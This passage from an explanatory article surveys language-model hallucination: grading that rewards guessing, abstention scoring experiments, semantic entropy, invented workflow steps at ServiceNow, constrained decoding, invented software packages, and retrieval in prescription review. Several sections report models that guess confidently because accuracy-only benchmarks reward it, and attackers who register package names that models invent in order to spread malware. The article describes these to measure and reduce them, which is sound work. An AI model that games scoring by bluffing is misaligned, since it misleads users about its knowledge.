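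Theory suggests that avoiding all errors limits what can be generated. Panigrahi (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studies an algorithm that sees example strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones. Some collections of languages cannot be generated with finitely many errors but can be with infinitely many, even if the error rate tends to zero. Because the result concerns abstract languages rather than facts about people, it cannot be used to calculate how many good answers a chatbot would have to withhold, which has to be measured.

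### Grading that rewards a guess

If models can abstain, later training could teach them to do it, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Suppose a model is asked for 3,650 birthdays that it does not know. If it guesses every time, it can expect about 10 points and 3,640 false answers, compared with no points if it abstains. Under this grading, any chance of being right gives guessing a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

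Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini never to abstain, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, which put it ahead of o4-mini, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. A form with required fields can also push a model to guess, because it leaves no room for "I don't know".

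This shows that an incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects the models that companies release. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though accuracy-based grading ranks it below its predecessor. OpenAI also acknowledges in its post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, which is a slip; the 2026 version has 3.) A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

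p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering. At 90% confidence this is 0.6, so it should answer. At 60% it is −0.6, so it should abstain. For a blind guess at a birthday it is −2.99. The break-even point is exactly 75%.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some human exams use them. Kalai and colleagues propose extending the idea by stating the penalty in each question, so a model can adjust its behaviour, and by putting the rule into the main benchmarks instead of a separate hallucination test that few developers look at.

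Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucinations, but their argument about grading applies to any model, with or without documents. When a search finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. This is relevant to the retrieval system that Lewis and colleagues built in 2020, which still answered when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Search may also not help with errors such as miscounted letters.

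### Tests of the proposed scoring

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested stated scoring on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when it wasn't told about the penalty and 0.18 when it was. The other three also improved, and all four abstained more as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero, which is worse than it would have scored by abstaining on every question.

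The experiment mainly tested which kind of grading favours a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading this check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who follows the rankings would leave it out. When the question stated a penalty, the check raised every model's score. Scores also rose with a stated penalty of zero, but in that case the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

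In other tests, models responded much less to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points on three sets of questions. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, almost never abstained, even at penalties where abstaining was nearly always the better choice. The prompts gave the penalty but not the confidence level above which answering is worthwhile, which may partly explain why the result differs from that of Kalai and colleagues.

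Wang and colleagues then had software decide whether each model should answer, by applying the correct threshold to the model's stated confidence. On very hard questions with high penalties, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved on those questions, so their stated confidence was useful. But it was too high, and they still scored below the zero that a model gets by never answering.

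Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposed wording in November 2026 on 12 versions of four small open models. With a target of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the target from 50% to 90% slightly lowered abstention, by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models had responded to the phrase they were offered rather than to the target. Even when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right, the target hardly affected their choice.

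Moon also trained one of these models, OLMo 3 7B, to follow two of the targets. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a target of 50%, but only 17% at the easier target of 30%, which it had not seen in training. At a target of 75% it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that share to more than 93%. Using separate software to apply the threshold worked better at a target of 50%, provided the software had first learned from similar questions how far to trust the model's confidence. When Moon set up the software on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, the results could be worse than never answering.

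Despite these failures, a model's confidence can still affect what it does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's decisions to abstain depended far more on its confidence than on the difficulty of the question. A model can abstain more often when it is unsure and still fail to adjust its cut-off to the stakes. Moon's models are also much smaller than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested, which did respond to the target, but too weakly.

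Some training methods now reward a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer differently. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists four, but notes that evaluations still grade answers only as right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal is limited because people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question. A model that follows one in a test may therefore still guess in ordinary use.

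### How often models invent facts without search

The February 2026 experiment also gives error rates for four leading models of that time, run with default settings, which do not include web search. The first three columns of figures show results for the models' ordinary answers, and the last three show results with the two-answer check.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right with check | Wrong with check | Abstained with check |
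|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

(The rates for wrong answers and abstentions follow from the published scores by subtraction, so they may be off by a point or two.)

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers at nearly the same rate for different reasons. Gemini answered far more questions correctly than Claude but almost never abstained, while Claude declined a third of the questions. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so these figures do not describe everyday use, and newer models have replaced all four.

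Some benchmarks leave out the questions that a model gets right and report how often it gives a wrong answer to the others. By that measure, the table gives 97% for Gemini 3 Pro, 86% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. For somewhat later models, the website Live in the Future lists results from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that uses the same measure: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were still correct. Its listed accuracy was 57%, so the 86% applies only to the other 43% of questions, and it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions.

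The rate can be much lower when abstaining is always correct and the prompt offers that option. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test that asked 57 models to classify 200 made-up microbe species and let them reply "NA" for any they didn't know. Overall, they invented a classification 34% of the time. The worst model, the small Llama 3.2 3B, did so for 92% of the names, and the best, GPT-5-nano, for 0.5%. GPT-5 did so for 2.5%, although it answered 44% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly. An unfamiliar name may be easier to recognize as unknown than a missing detail about a real person.

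### What disagreement between answers reveals

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday, and a person who saw all three would know not to trust any of them. Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 method, which groups sampled answers by meaning, turns this into a score called semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. (Farquhar and colleagues also have a version that weights each answer by its probability.) If ten samples give ten different birthdays, H is 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. If six name one variant of the sotorasib target and four name the other, H is 0.67. If all ten agree, H is zero, whether or not the answer is true.

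The two-answer check in the 2026 experiment is a simpler version of the same idea. It removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already declined many of the questions, so its remaining errors may have been made with higher confidence. The check also discarded some right answers, lowering Gemini's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Grok's by 13. These drops give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost when a crude method is used for abstention.

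Most of the errors that survived were ones the model made twice. A model that has no information about a birthday spreads its probability over many dates, so two samples rarely match. But if it gives one false answer a probability of 95%, ten samples will all agree on that answer about 60% of the time, and at 99% they will do so about 90% of the time. A model can give a false answer this much probability because its training text repeats a misconception, or because it handles a task badly in the same way each time. DeepSeek-V3 counted the Ds in its own name ten times and was wrong every time, but it gave only two different answers, so many pairs of those answers would have passed the check.

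## Workflow steps and software packages that do not exist

Many programs that use language models need structured output, which has a fixed form such as a table or JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields and values. These programs often can't use "I don't know" as an answer, even though a person asking a chatbot for a birthday could. A model can follow the required format exactly and still invent the contents.

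ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, encountered invented steps when it built a system that turns a written request into a workflow, a series of steps that run automatically. *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Béchard and Marquez Ayala, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants to log the time whenever a new issue arrives and copy the issue into the "problem" table. The correct JSON contains a trigger (a new row in the "issue" table) and two steps, "log" and "create_record". Suppose the model writes "copy_record" instead of "create_record", and the customer's system has no such step. The JSON is still well formed, because the format only requires some text in that field, but the workflow cannot run.

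The platform has tens of thousands of possible steps, and customers add their own, so a model cannot learn them all in training. Database table names also vary between customers. These names follow patterns, unlike birthdays, so a model can easily invent a plausible one.

### Training a retriever to find real names

To address this, ServiceNow retrieved real step and table names and put them in the prompt. Ready-made embedding models retrieved these names poorly because they had learned to match sentences with sentences, and this task required matching a request with a JSON record. The 110-million-parameter model that the researchers chose found 42.5% of the needed steps in its top 15 suggestions and 17% of the needed tables in its top 10. A ready-made model more than 40 times larger found 56% of the steps and 49% of the tables.

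The researchers then trained the small model on about 15,000 pairs of a request and a matching step, and 1,500 pairs of a request and a matching table. They added mismatched pairs, some random and some that a search engine might confuse. Training minimized this quantity:

L = ½ [Y D² + (1 − Y) max(0, ½ − D)²]

D is one minus the cosine between the two vectors, and Y is 1 for a matching pair and 0 for a mismatched one. A matching pair with a cosine of 0.6 has a D of 0.4 and a loss of 0.08. Training reduces this loss by pulling the vectors together. A mismatched pair adds nothing to the loss if its cosine is 0.5 or lower. After training, the small model found 74.3% of the steps and 76.6% of the tables.

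The researchers trained the language model separately, on about 2,900 workflows with suggested names in the prompt. The suggestions included every name each workflow needed, except those of the most common steps, which the researchers expected the model to memorize. The model could therefore learn to copy names instead of composing them.

For the test, expert users typed 157 realistic requests. The table shows the results for four sizes of StarCoderBase, a 2023 model for writing code. The last two columns give the overlap between the generated steps and the correct ones, from 0 to 1.

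| Parameters | Invented steps, no retrieval | Invented steps, retrieval | Invented tables, no retrieval | Invented tables, retrieval | Overlap, no retrieval | Overlap, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15.7% | 7.2% | 19.2% | 4.4% | 0.645 | 0.619 |
| 3 billion | 14.0% | 1.7% | 21.4% | 3.0% | 0.648 | 0.641 |
| 7 billion | 13.7% | 1.9% | 20.6% | 4.2% | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| 15.5 billion | 16.0% | 4.0% | 19.4% | 1.6% | 0.662 | 0.667 |

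Every model produced valid JSON, so a format check would have caught none of the invented names. The system also used greedy decoding, so none of them came from random sampling.

Retrieval removed most of the invented names, but the overlap with the correct steps hardly changed, so the model evidently did not replace the invented steps with the right ones. In one example, the retriever failed to suggest "send_slack_message", and the model used the common step "send_notification", which exists and will run but isn't what the user wanted. Retrieval did help with triggers, where the 7-billion-parameter model got 66% exactly right, up from 55%.

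Béchard and Marquez Ayala also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on workflows from five other deployments of the platform, where between 7% and 76% of the steps were absent from the training data. On average, the model invented 1.8% of steps and 6.6% of tables with suggestions, and 2.0% of steps and 42.8% of tables without them. In place of suggested steps, it used steps from its training data. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of retrieval for tables, because the model was trained with suggestions. A model trained without them might have invented fewer tables.

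Since some invented names remained, the released product looks for generated steps that do not exist and asks the user to fix them.

### One call for the outline and one for each step

The 2024 experiment covered only the outline of a workflow. A complete workflow also needs inputs, such as which rows of a table to read, and these give the model more chances to invent names. ServiceNow therefore split the task. The example request in *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues, 2025) is to find all incidents assigned to a user who becomes inactive and reassign them to the user's manager.

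The first call to the model produces an outline that lists the trigger and the steps, each with the part of the request it corresponds to. For the trigger, that part is "every time a user becomes inactive". Software uses that phrase to retrieve the table "sys_user", the column "active" and the value "false", and a second call writes them into the trigger's inputs. Each later step that needs inputs gets its own call, so a workflow with N steps takes at most N + 1 calls.

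The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model for both kinds of call and compared it with larger models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, that received detailed instructions instead of training. They scored each workflow by how many edits would turn it into a reference workflow. On complete workflows, their model beat the best larger model by 7.2% on 108 requests from expert users and by 12.4% on 1,072 workflows from ten customers. It did worse than Gemini on loops and parallel branches. The score does not account for broken logic, such as an ELSE without an IF, which GPT-4o produced in about 17% of the workflows for the expert users' requests.

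To measure how much the retriever contributed to the remaining errors, the researchers included every needed step among the suggestions. The trained model's outline score rose only from 77.5 to 78.8, and GPT-4o's from 70.5 to 74.7. Most of the errors therefore came from how the models chose and arranged the suggested steps. The 2025 study did not measure the rate of invented names again, so it doesn't show whether the new design reduced that rate further. In *Generating a Low-code Complete Workflow via Task Decomposition and RAG*, Marquez Ayala and Béchard (2024) acknowledge that a model is not guaranteed to use the names it retrieves.

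### When the form forbids "unknown"

ServiceNow's models learned the JSON format from examples. Developers can also enforce a format with constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the required form. It sets the probability of each blocked token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one:

p′_i = p_i / Z for every allowed token, where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens

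Suppose a form has a field for which table to use, and the request doesn't include that information. The model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "unknown", 0.25 to table A and 0.15 to table B. If the form doesn't allow "unknown", the remaining probabilities add up to Z = 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. Dividing by Z raises the probability of A to 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 and that of B to 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375.

The model has no new information about the tables, and A is still more likely than B by five to three. But 60% of runs would have answered that the table was unknown, and now every run names one. With greedy decoding, the answer changes from always "unknown" to always A. The finished form contains only the letter A, which looks the same as an A that the model gave 99% probability. Fixed slots in a hazard analysis can have the same effect. Software could record a low Z as a warning sign, but Z can also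 be low because the model was likely to begin with a blank space or a polite phrase.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that such blocking cannot make the right answer less likely, as long as the form allows the right answer and the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same. At each token, the probability of the right answer is divided by a Z that is never greater than one, so it cannot fall. If A is right in the example, its probability rises from 0.25 to 0.625.

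However, the proof concerns only accuracy, which counts right answers and ignores wrong ones. The probability of wrongly answering B also rises by a factor of 2.5, from 0.15 to 0.375. If the right entry is "unknown", the condition fails, and the probability of a correct form drops from 0.60 to zero.

### A permitted null and a list of real names

One repair is to allow a null, a value that marks a field as deliberately empty. In the example, the model could then keep its 0.60 on an honest answer. The prompt has to explain this option, because the software will still block the answer if the model puts its 0.60 on the word "unknown" and the form accepts only "null". Even with an explanation, the model may not use the option, since training may have rewarded guesses over abstention. A null can also be ambiguous, since it could mean that the request didn't name a table, that the step doesn't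 need one, or that the retriever failed to find it.

The other fix is to limit the field to a list of allowed values from the knowledge base. If the list contains every step in the customer's system, the model can write "create_record" but cannot finish a nonexistent step such as "copy_record". This rules out invented names as long as the list is correct and current. Béchard and Marquez Ayala considered it as a complement to retrieval, but pointed out that it does not help the model decide which step to use.

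Blocking package names that are not on the official list can lead the model to a wrong name, because the software checks one token at a time. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends "google-protobuf" for Python, when the real package is "protobuf" and the official list has no "google-protobuf". If the model has already written "google-", the software can block "protobuf" from following but cannot delete "google-". The model must then complete some real name that begins that way, perhaps a package for Google's cloud storage.

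The two repairs work best together. If a model is given a list of real tables but no null option, it will still name a table when its doubt is 0.60. Because that table exists, a check for invented names will no longer catch the error.

### Whether a fixed format makes models less accurate

Researchers disagree about how much a required format lowers accuracy, and whether the loss comes from asking for the format or from enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats. Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it by blocking tokens lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Most of the loss disappeared when the models answered freely first and then formatted their answers.

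Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or nothing when the format was requested but not enforced. When it was enforced, GPT-5.4-nano gained 2 points on mathematics with JSON but lost 59 with XML.

Nguyen and colleagues also attribute most of the problem to the prompt. When they kept the prompt and format the same for eleven open models, blocking tokens left accuracy unchanged or improved it. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from rules that define a valid answer, for example by its type or length.

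*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between -3.4 and +5.7 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports an even wider spread. Enforcement raised one weak model's score from 0% to 75% but cut that of Hermes-4-405B, a very large model, from 92.5% to 35.0%.

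These results do not necessarily contradict Nguyen and colleagues' proof, which covers only blocking in the final answer, after the reasoning is complete. A form that also restricts the reasoning can help or hurt. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) explains that small models may be hurt most because they need to write down intermediate results, and a rigid form may have no good place for them. The model can then give a wrong answer in a valid form. A developer has to test the particular model and format, and should usually let the model reason before it fills in the form.

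The accuracy figures from Lee and colleagues' and Nguyen and colleagues' tests don't show whether a model writes "unknown" when information is missing, because every reasoning problem in those tests has a right answer that the form allows.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that anyone can download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. For example, the command "pip install", followed by a name, fetches the package with that name from PyPI. Language models write these names from memory and sometimes invent them. An attacker can then register an invented name and upload malicious code, which reaches anyone who follows the model's advice.

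*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) measured how often models name packages that do not exist. The researchers generated 576,000 code samples by giving 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. Half the tasks came from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from the install commands, and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They looked up every name in a copy of the registry's list.

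Of 2.23 million package names generated by the models, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist, including 205,474 different names. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all versions of GPT, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The researchers treat their figures as a lower bound because attackers may already have registered some invented names, which would then be counted as real.

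Other errors push the count upwards. Python comes with built-in modules such as "math", which are real but not listed on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight small models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* and found that counting these modules as inventions could raise the Python hallucination rate by up to 9.4 points.

### The same invented names come back

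To test whether the inventions were random, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times on four models. The same name recurred all ten times in 43% of cases and never recurred in 39%. If every name had a 50% chance of recurring on each run, only about 0.1% would recur all ten times and another 0.1% would never recur. Some inventions are therefore one-time errors, but many recur whenever the model is given the same prompt.

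Asking twice and comparing the answers would not catch these stable errors. They also help attackers, because an invented name that the model repeats will reach more victims.

Changing how the model samples didn't remove the problem either. In the OpenAI models, the rate rose only slightly as the temperature went from 0 to 1, but sharply between 1 and 2. When Spracklen and colleagues limited sampling to the more probable tokens, the rate rose by 1.16% on average. In Djire and colleagues' tests, greedy decoding lowered the average rate from 29.7% to 25.6%, but raised it from 49% to 71% for one small DeepSeek model writing Rust.

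Three of the four models could tell real packages from ones they had invented more than 75% of the time when the researchers asked about each name directly, so they had some relevant knowledge that they did not use while writing the list.

### What retrieval and a list of packages can prevent

Spracklen and colleagues tested retrieval on two open models. They built a collection of 65,000 statements about what the 20,000 most popular Python packages can do, and added the five most relevant to each prompt. The rate of invented package names fell from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama and from 16.1% to 12.2% for DeepSeek Coder. Further training on answers without invented names lowered DeepSeek's rate to 2.7%, but its score on a standard programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

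The benefit of retrieval also depended on the collection. Across the eight models Djire and colleagues tested, retrieval lowered the average hallucination rate from 29.7% to 18.1%, so models evidently still wrote other package names when the prompt was full of real ones. The rate fell by 10.7 points in Python, 23.4 in Ruby and 24.9 in Rust, but rose by 12.7 points in JavaScript, where seven of the eight models got worse. Djire and colleagues suspect the JavaScript index or the retrieval settings.

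Limiting a model to a list of allowed package names can eliminate invented names from install commands. Liu and colleagues' PackMonitor detects these commands and, while the model is writing a package name, blocks any token that cannot lead to one of the 706,618 names on PyPI. With PackMonitor, the rate of invented names in these commands fell to zero on five open models. For DeepSeek Coder, the rate was 8.4% without any remedy and 5.8% with retrieval. The check added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response and did not harm performance on a programming test.

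Liu and colleagues did not test whether the packages were the right ones for the task. Djire and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing package descriptions. Only about 13% to 15% of the names their models recommended, with or without a remedy, were among the packages that best matched the task. Similar descriptions are a rough guide to usefulness, but the figure shows that the share of recommended packages that fit the task can be far lower than the share that exist.

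Newer models invent fewer packages than most of those from 2024. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts to five models without retrieval, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names the models gave did not exist. This is close to the 2024 figures for commercial models, and DeepSeek, the open model, did no worse than the others, unlike the open models of 2024. The comparison is approximate, because Churilov took names only from code and install commands and did not ask the models to list packages. Churilov also collected only one answer per prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer models still repeat an invented name ten times out of ten.

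All five models invented the same 104 package names, 54 of which differ from a real package's name by one character. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names came from only one model.

An attacker can turn an invented name into a real one by registering it. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, 25 had become real packages within about six months, and at least one of these contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them. PackMonitor would allow the name of any malicious package that was on the registry's list when it copied the list. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that a list of packages known to be safe would work better, but people would have to keep checking and updating it.

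## Prescriptions checked against drug package inserts

A list of allowed names can stop a model from inventing a software package, but it doesn't include what each package is for. A hospital's drug codes can do more, because software can use them to fetch each drug's package insert, which lists the drug's approved uses, doses and risks. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had a language model check outpatient prescriptions at Shanghai Changhai Hospital for errors, with and without the inserts in its prompt. They separately compared pharmacists' reviews of the prescriptions with and without the system's help.

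The model was Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters. The hospital ran a compressed version with greedy decoding, on its own server so that no patient data left its network. A model of this size is unreliable on drug safety by itself. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) gave five models from the previous Qwen generation multiple-choice questions with five options, so guessing would score 20%. The 14-billion-parameter version picked the right approved use for a drug 50% of the time. No version scored above 27% on contraindications, the conditions in which a patient must not take a drug, probably because ordinary text rarely mentions them. Wikipedia's drug articles included 20% of the approved uses that the researchers looked for and 10% of the contraindications.

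### From drug code to alert

The hospital's knowledge base has 583 entries, all from package inserts, which are the legally binding reference in China. Each entry has five labelled fields: indications (approved uses), dosage and administration, contraindications, interactions, and precautions for special populations.

Suppose a patient whose only recorded diagnosis is high blood pressure is prescribed amlodipine, which lowers blood pressure, and omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid. The software reads the two drug codes, fetches each drug's record by exact-match lookup, and copies the records' fields into the prompt. The rest of the prompt defines the model's role as adviser, not decision-maker, lists nine things to check, and sets the output format.

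The model might then return an alert that omeprazole does not fit the recorded diagnosis, with the indications field of the drug's insert as evidence and a recommendation to ask the doctor to confirm why the patient needs it. A pharmacist accepts, revises or dismisses the alert and can add problems that the model missed. If the insert changes, staff edit one database record and do not have to retrain anything.

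### When no record matches

The lookup can fail when the hospital's computer system codes a drug inconsistently, or when the drug is not among the 583 entries, which cover only some of the hospital's drugs. The software then adds no insert for that drug and alerts the pharmacist to check it by hand.

This safeguard is sensible, but the study did not test it, because the knowledge base covered every drug in the test prescriptions. It also cannot catch a wrong code that belongs to a different drug, because the lookup succeeds and returns the wrong insert.

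*Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes an experiment with 500 American drug recalls in which an exact lookup passed on mistakes from an earlier search. The questions named a medical condition but not the drug, so a keyword search first had to find the drug's label. A lookup then used the drug's identity to fetch the recall notice. The search found the right label 77.4% of the time, and the lookup worked in all of those cases. When the search found a different drug for the same condition, the lookup returned that drug's notice. A prescription already identifies the drug, so the hospital can skip the keyword search.

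Drug names can also differ without any coding error. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DrugClaw, a question-answering system that uses a table of synonyms so that "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" lead to the same records. DrugClaw declined to answer 41% to 48% of 3,772 drug questions, depending on its settings. Among the refusals that a separate model could grade, the reference answer was also "no data" in 91% to 97% of cases. For the other systems, including GPT-5-mini without retrieval, the figure was 1% to 5%. A refusal from a model without retrieval is therefore little evidence of whether a record exists.

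### Hallucinations with and without the inserts

The model reviewed the same 213 prescriptions with and without the package inserts. Two senior pharmacists looked for hallucinations, which Liu and colleagues defined as statements that contradict the package insert or established clinical guidance. A deputy chief pharmacist settled disagreements. Hallucinations appeared in the reviews of 42 prescriptions (19.7%) without the inserts and 10 (4.7%) with them.

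| | Hallucination with inserts | No hallucination with inserts |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination without inserts** | 9 | 33 |
| **No hallucination without inserts** | 1 | 170 |

Only the 34 prescriptions whose result changed give information about the effect of the inserts. If the inserts made no difference, about 17 should have changed in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

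(|33 − 1| − 1)² / (33 + 1) = 28.3

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 28.3 would arise far less than once in a thousand times. Random sampling can't explain the difference either, because decoding was greedy.

The model reported 101 problems without the inserts and 94 with them, while the number that were not hallucinations rose from 59 to 84, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less.

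Both hallucination rates are probably too low, because the pharmacists judged only the problems that the model reported. If it approved a prescription for a false reason, the error was not counted. Greedy decoding, on the other hand, may have raised both rates. Qwen's documentation warns against using it when the model reasons at length before answering, because it can degrade the output and cause endless repetition. If the hospital ran the model in that mode, other settings might have produced fewer errors in both conditions.

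### Why interaction errors remained

Of the 42 hallucinations without inserts, 19 were wrong dosing advice, 16 were drug interactions that the inserts do not mention, and 7 were false indications. Eight of the 10 hallucinations with inserts were interactions, so interaction errors fell by half, while dosing and indication errors together fell from 26 to 2.

A dose or an approved use usually appears in one field of one insert, so the model can copy it. An interaction involves two drugs, and a prescription with n drugs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1 for two drugs, 3 for three and 10 for five. Most of the eight remaining interaction errors came from prescriptions with more than two drugs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may go beyond the supplied text when information from several inserts overlaps.

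An insert may also warn about a class of drugs without naming every member. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who takes abemaciclib for breast cancer and rifampin for tuberculosis. Rifampin is a strong inducer of CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down many drugs, which means it makes the body produce more of that enzyme. If the abemaciclib insert warns only about "strong CYP3A4 inducers", the model has to identify rifampin as one. The paper's system stores drugs, ingredients and classes in a linked network, so software can make that connection without relying on the model's memory.

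None of the Shanghai prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction, so the study counted interactions that the model invented but could not test whether it would notice a dangerous one. In Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, five chatbots with web access but no hospital knowledge base reviewed 100 prescriptions from a pharmacists' competition. The chatbots found between 30% and 73% of the 33 interactions. Qwen3.5-plus found the most, but it caught only 17% of the drugs that did not fit the diagnosis. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test a day later, the results of Qwen and Doubao varied most on those two types of error.

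### Pharmacists with the system

Two junior pharmacists, each with one to two years' experience, took part in the separate comparison. One reviewed a prescription unaided and the other with the system's alerts, and they swapped roles after a two-week break. An expert panel had judged 62 of the 213 prescriptions inappropriate, 51 of them because a drug did not fit the diagnosis.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity (inappropriate prescriptions caught) | Specificity (sound prescriptions passed) |
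|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 82.6% | 55% | 94.0% |
| Pharmacist with system | 97.2% | 98% | 96.7% |
| System alone, with inserts | 93.0% | 100% | 90.1% |

The system raised 15 false alarms, of which the pharmacists dismissed 10 and accepted 5. They also dismissed one correct alert. Average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes, not counting the 15 to 30 seconds the model spent on each prescription beforehand.

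These results don't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the pharmacists received the model's judgement, the text of the inserts and a selection of suspect prescriptions together. To separate these effects, the hospital would have needed one group of pharmacists working with the model but no inserts, and another with the inserts but no model. Liu and colleagues also give no accuracy figure for the model without inserts, so we can't tell how much the inserts contributed to the model's own 93.0% accuracy.

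Some of the gain may come simply from having the right text at hand. In Zhu and colleagues' study, a senior pharmacist found 17 problems when reviewing 100 inpatient cases from memory, and 37 when reviewing them again with passages retrieved from package inserts. The comparison favors retrieval, because the second review also served as the answer key and a second look might have turned up more problems anyway.

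Zhu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of retrieval in a test without pharmacists. They used more than 1,000 faulty prescriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated to violate particular inserts. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of errors caught. A model without inserts scored 0.45, and a model given the whole insert scored 0.66. Their full system, which retrieves only the rules that apply to the patient, scored 0.86. The full system also divides the review into smaller checks, so better retrieval may not account for all of the gain over 0.66. On the real inpatient cases, the full system scored 0.72.

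### The insert as source and answer key

Hallucinations in the Shanghai experiment were judged partly against the same inserts that the software had put in the prompt. The fall from 42 to 10 therefore partly measures how closely the model followed its source.

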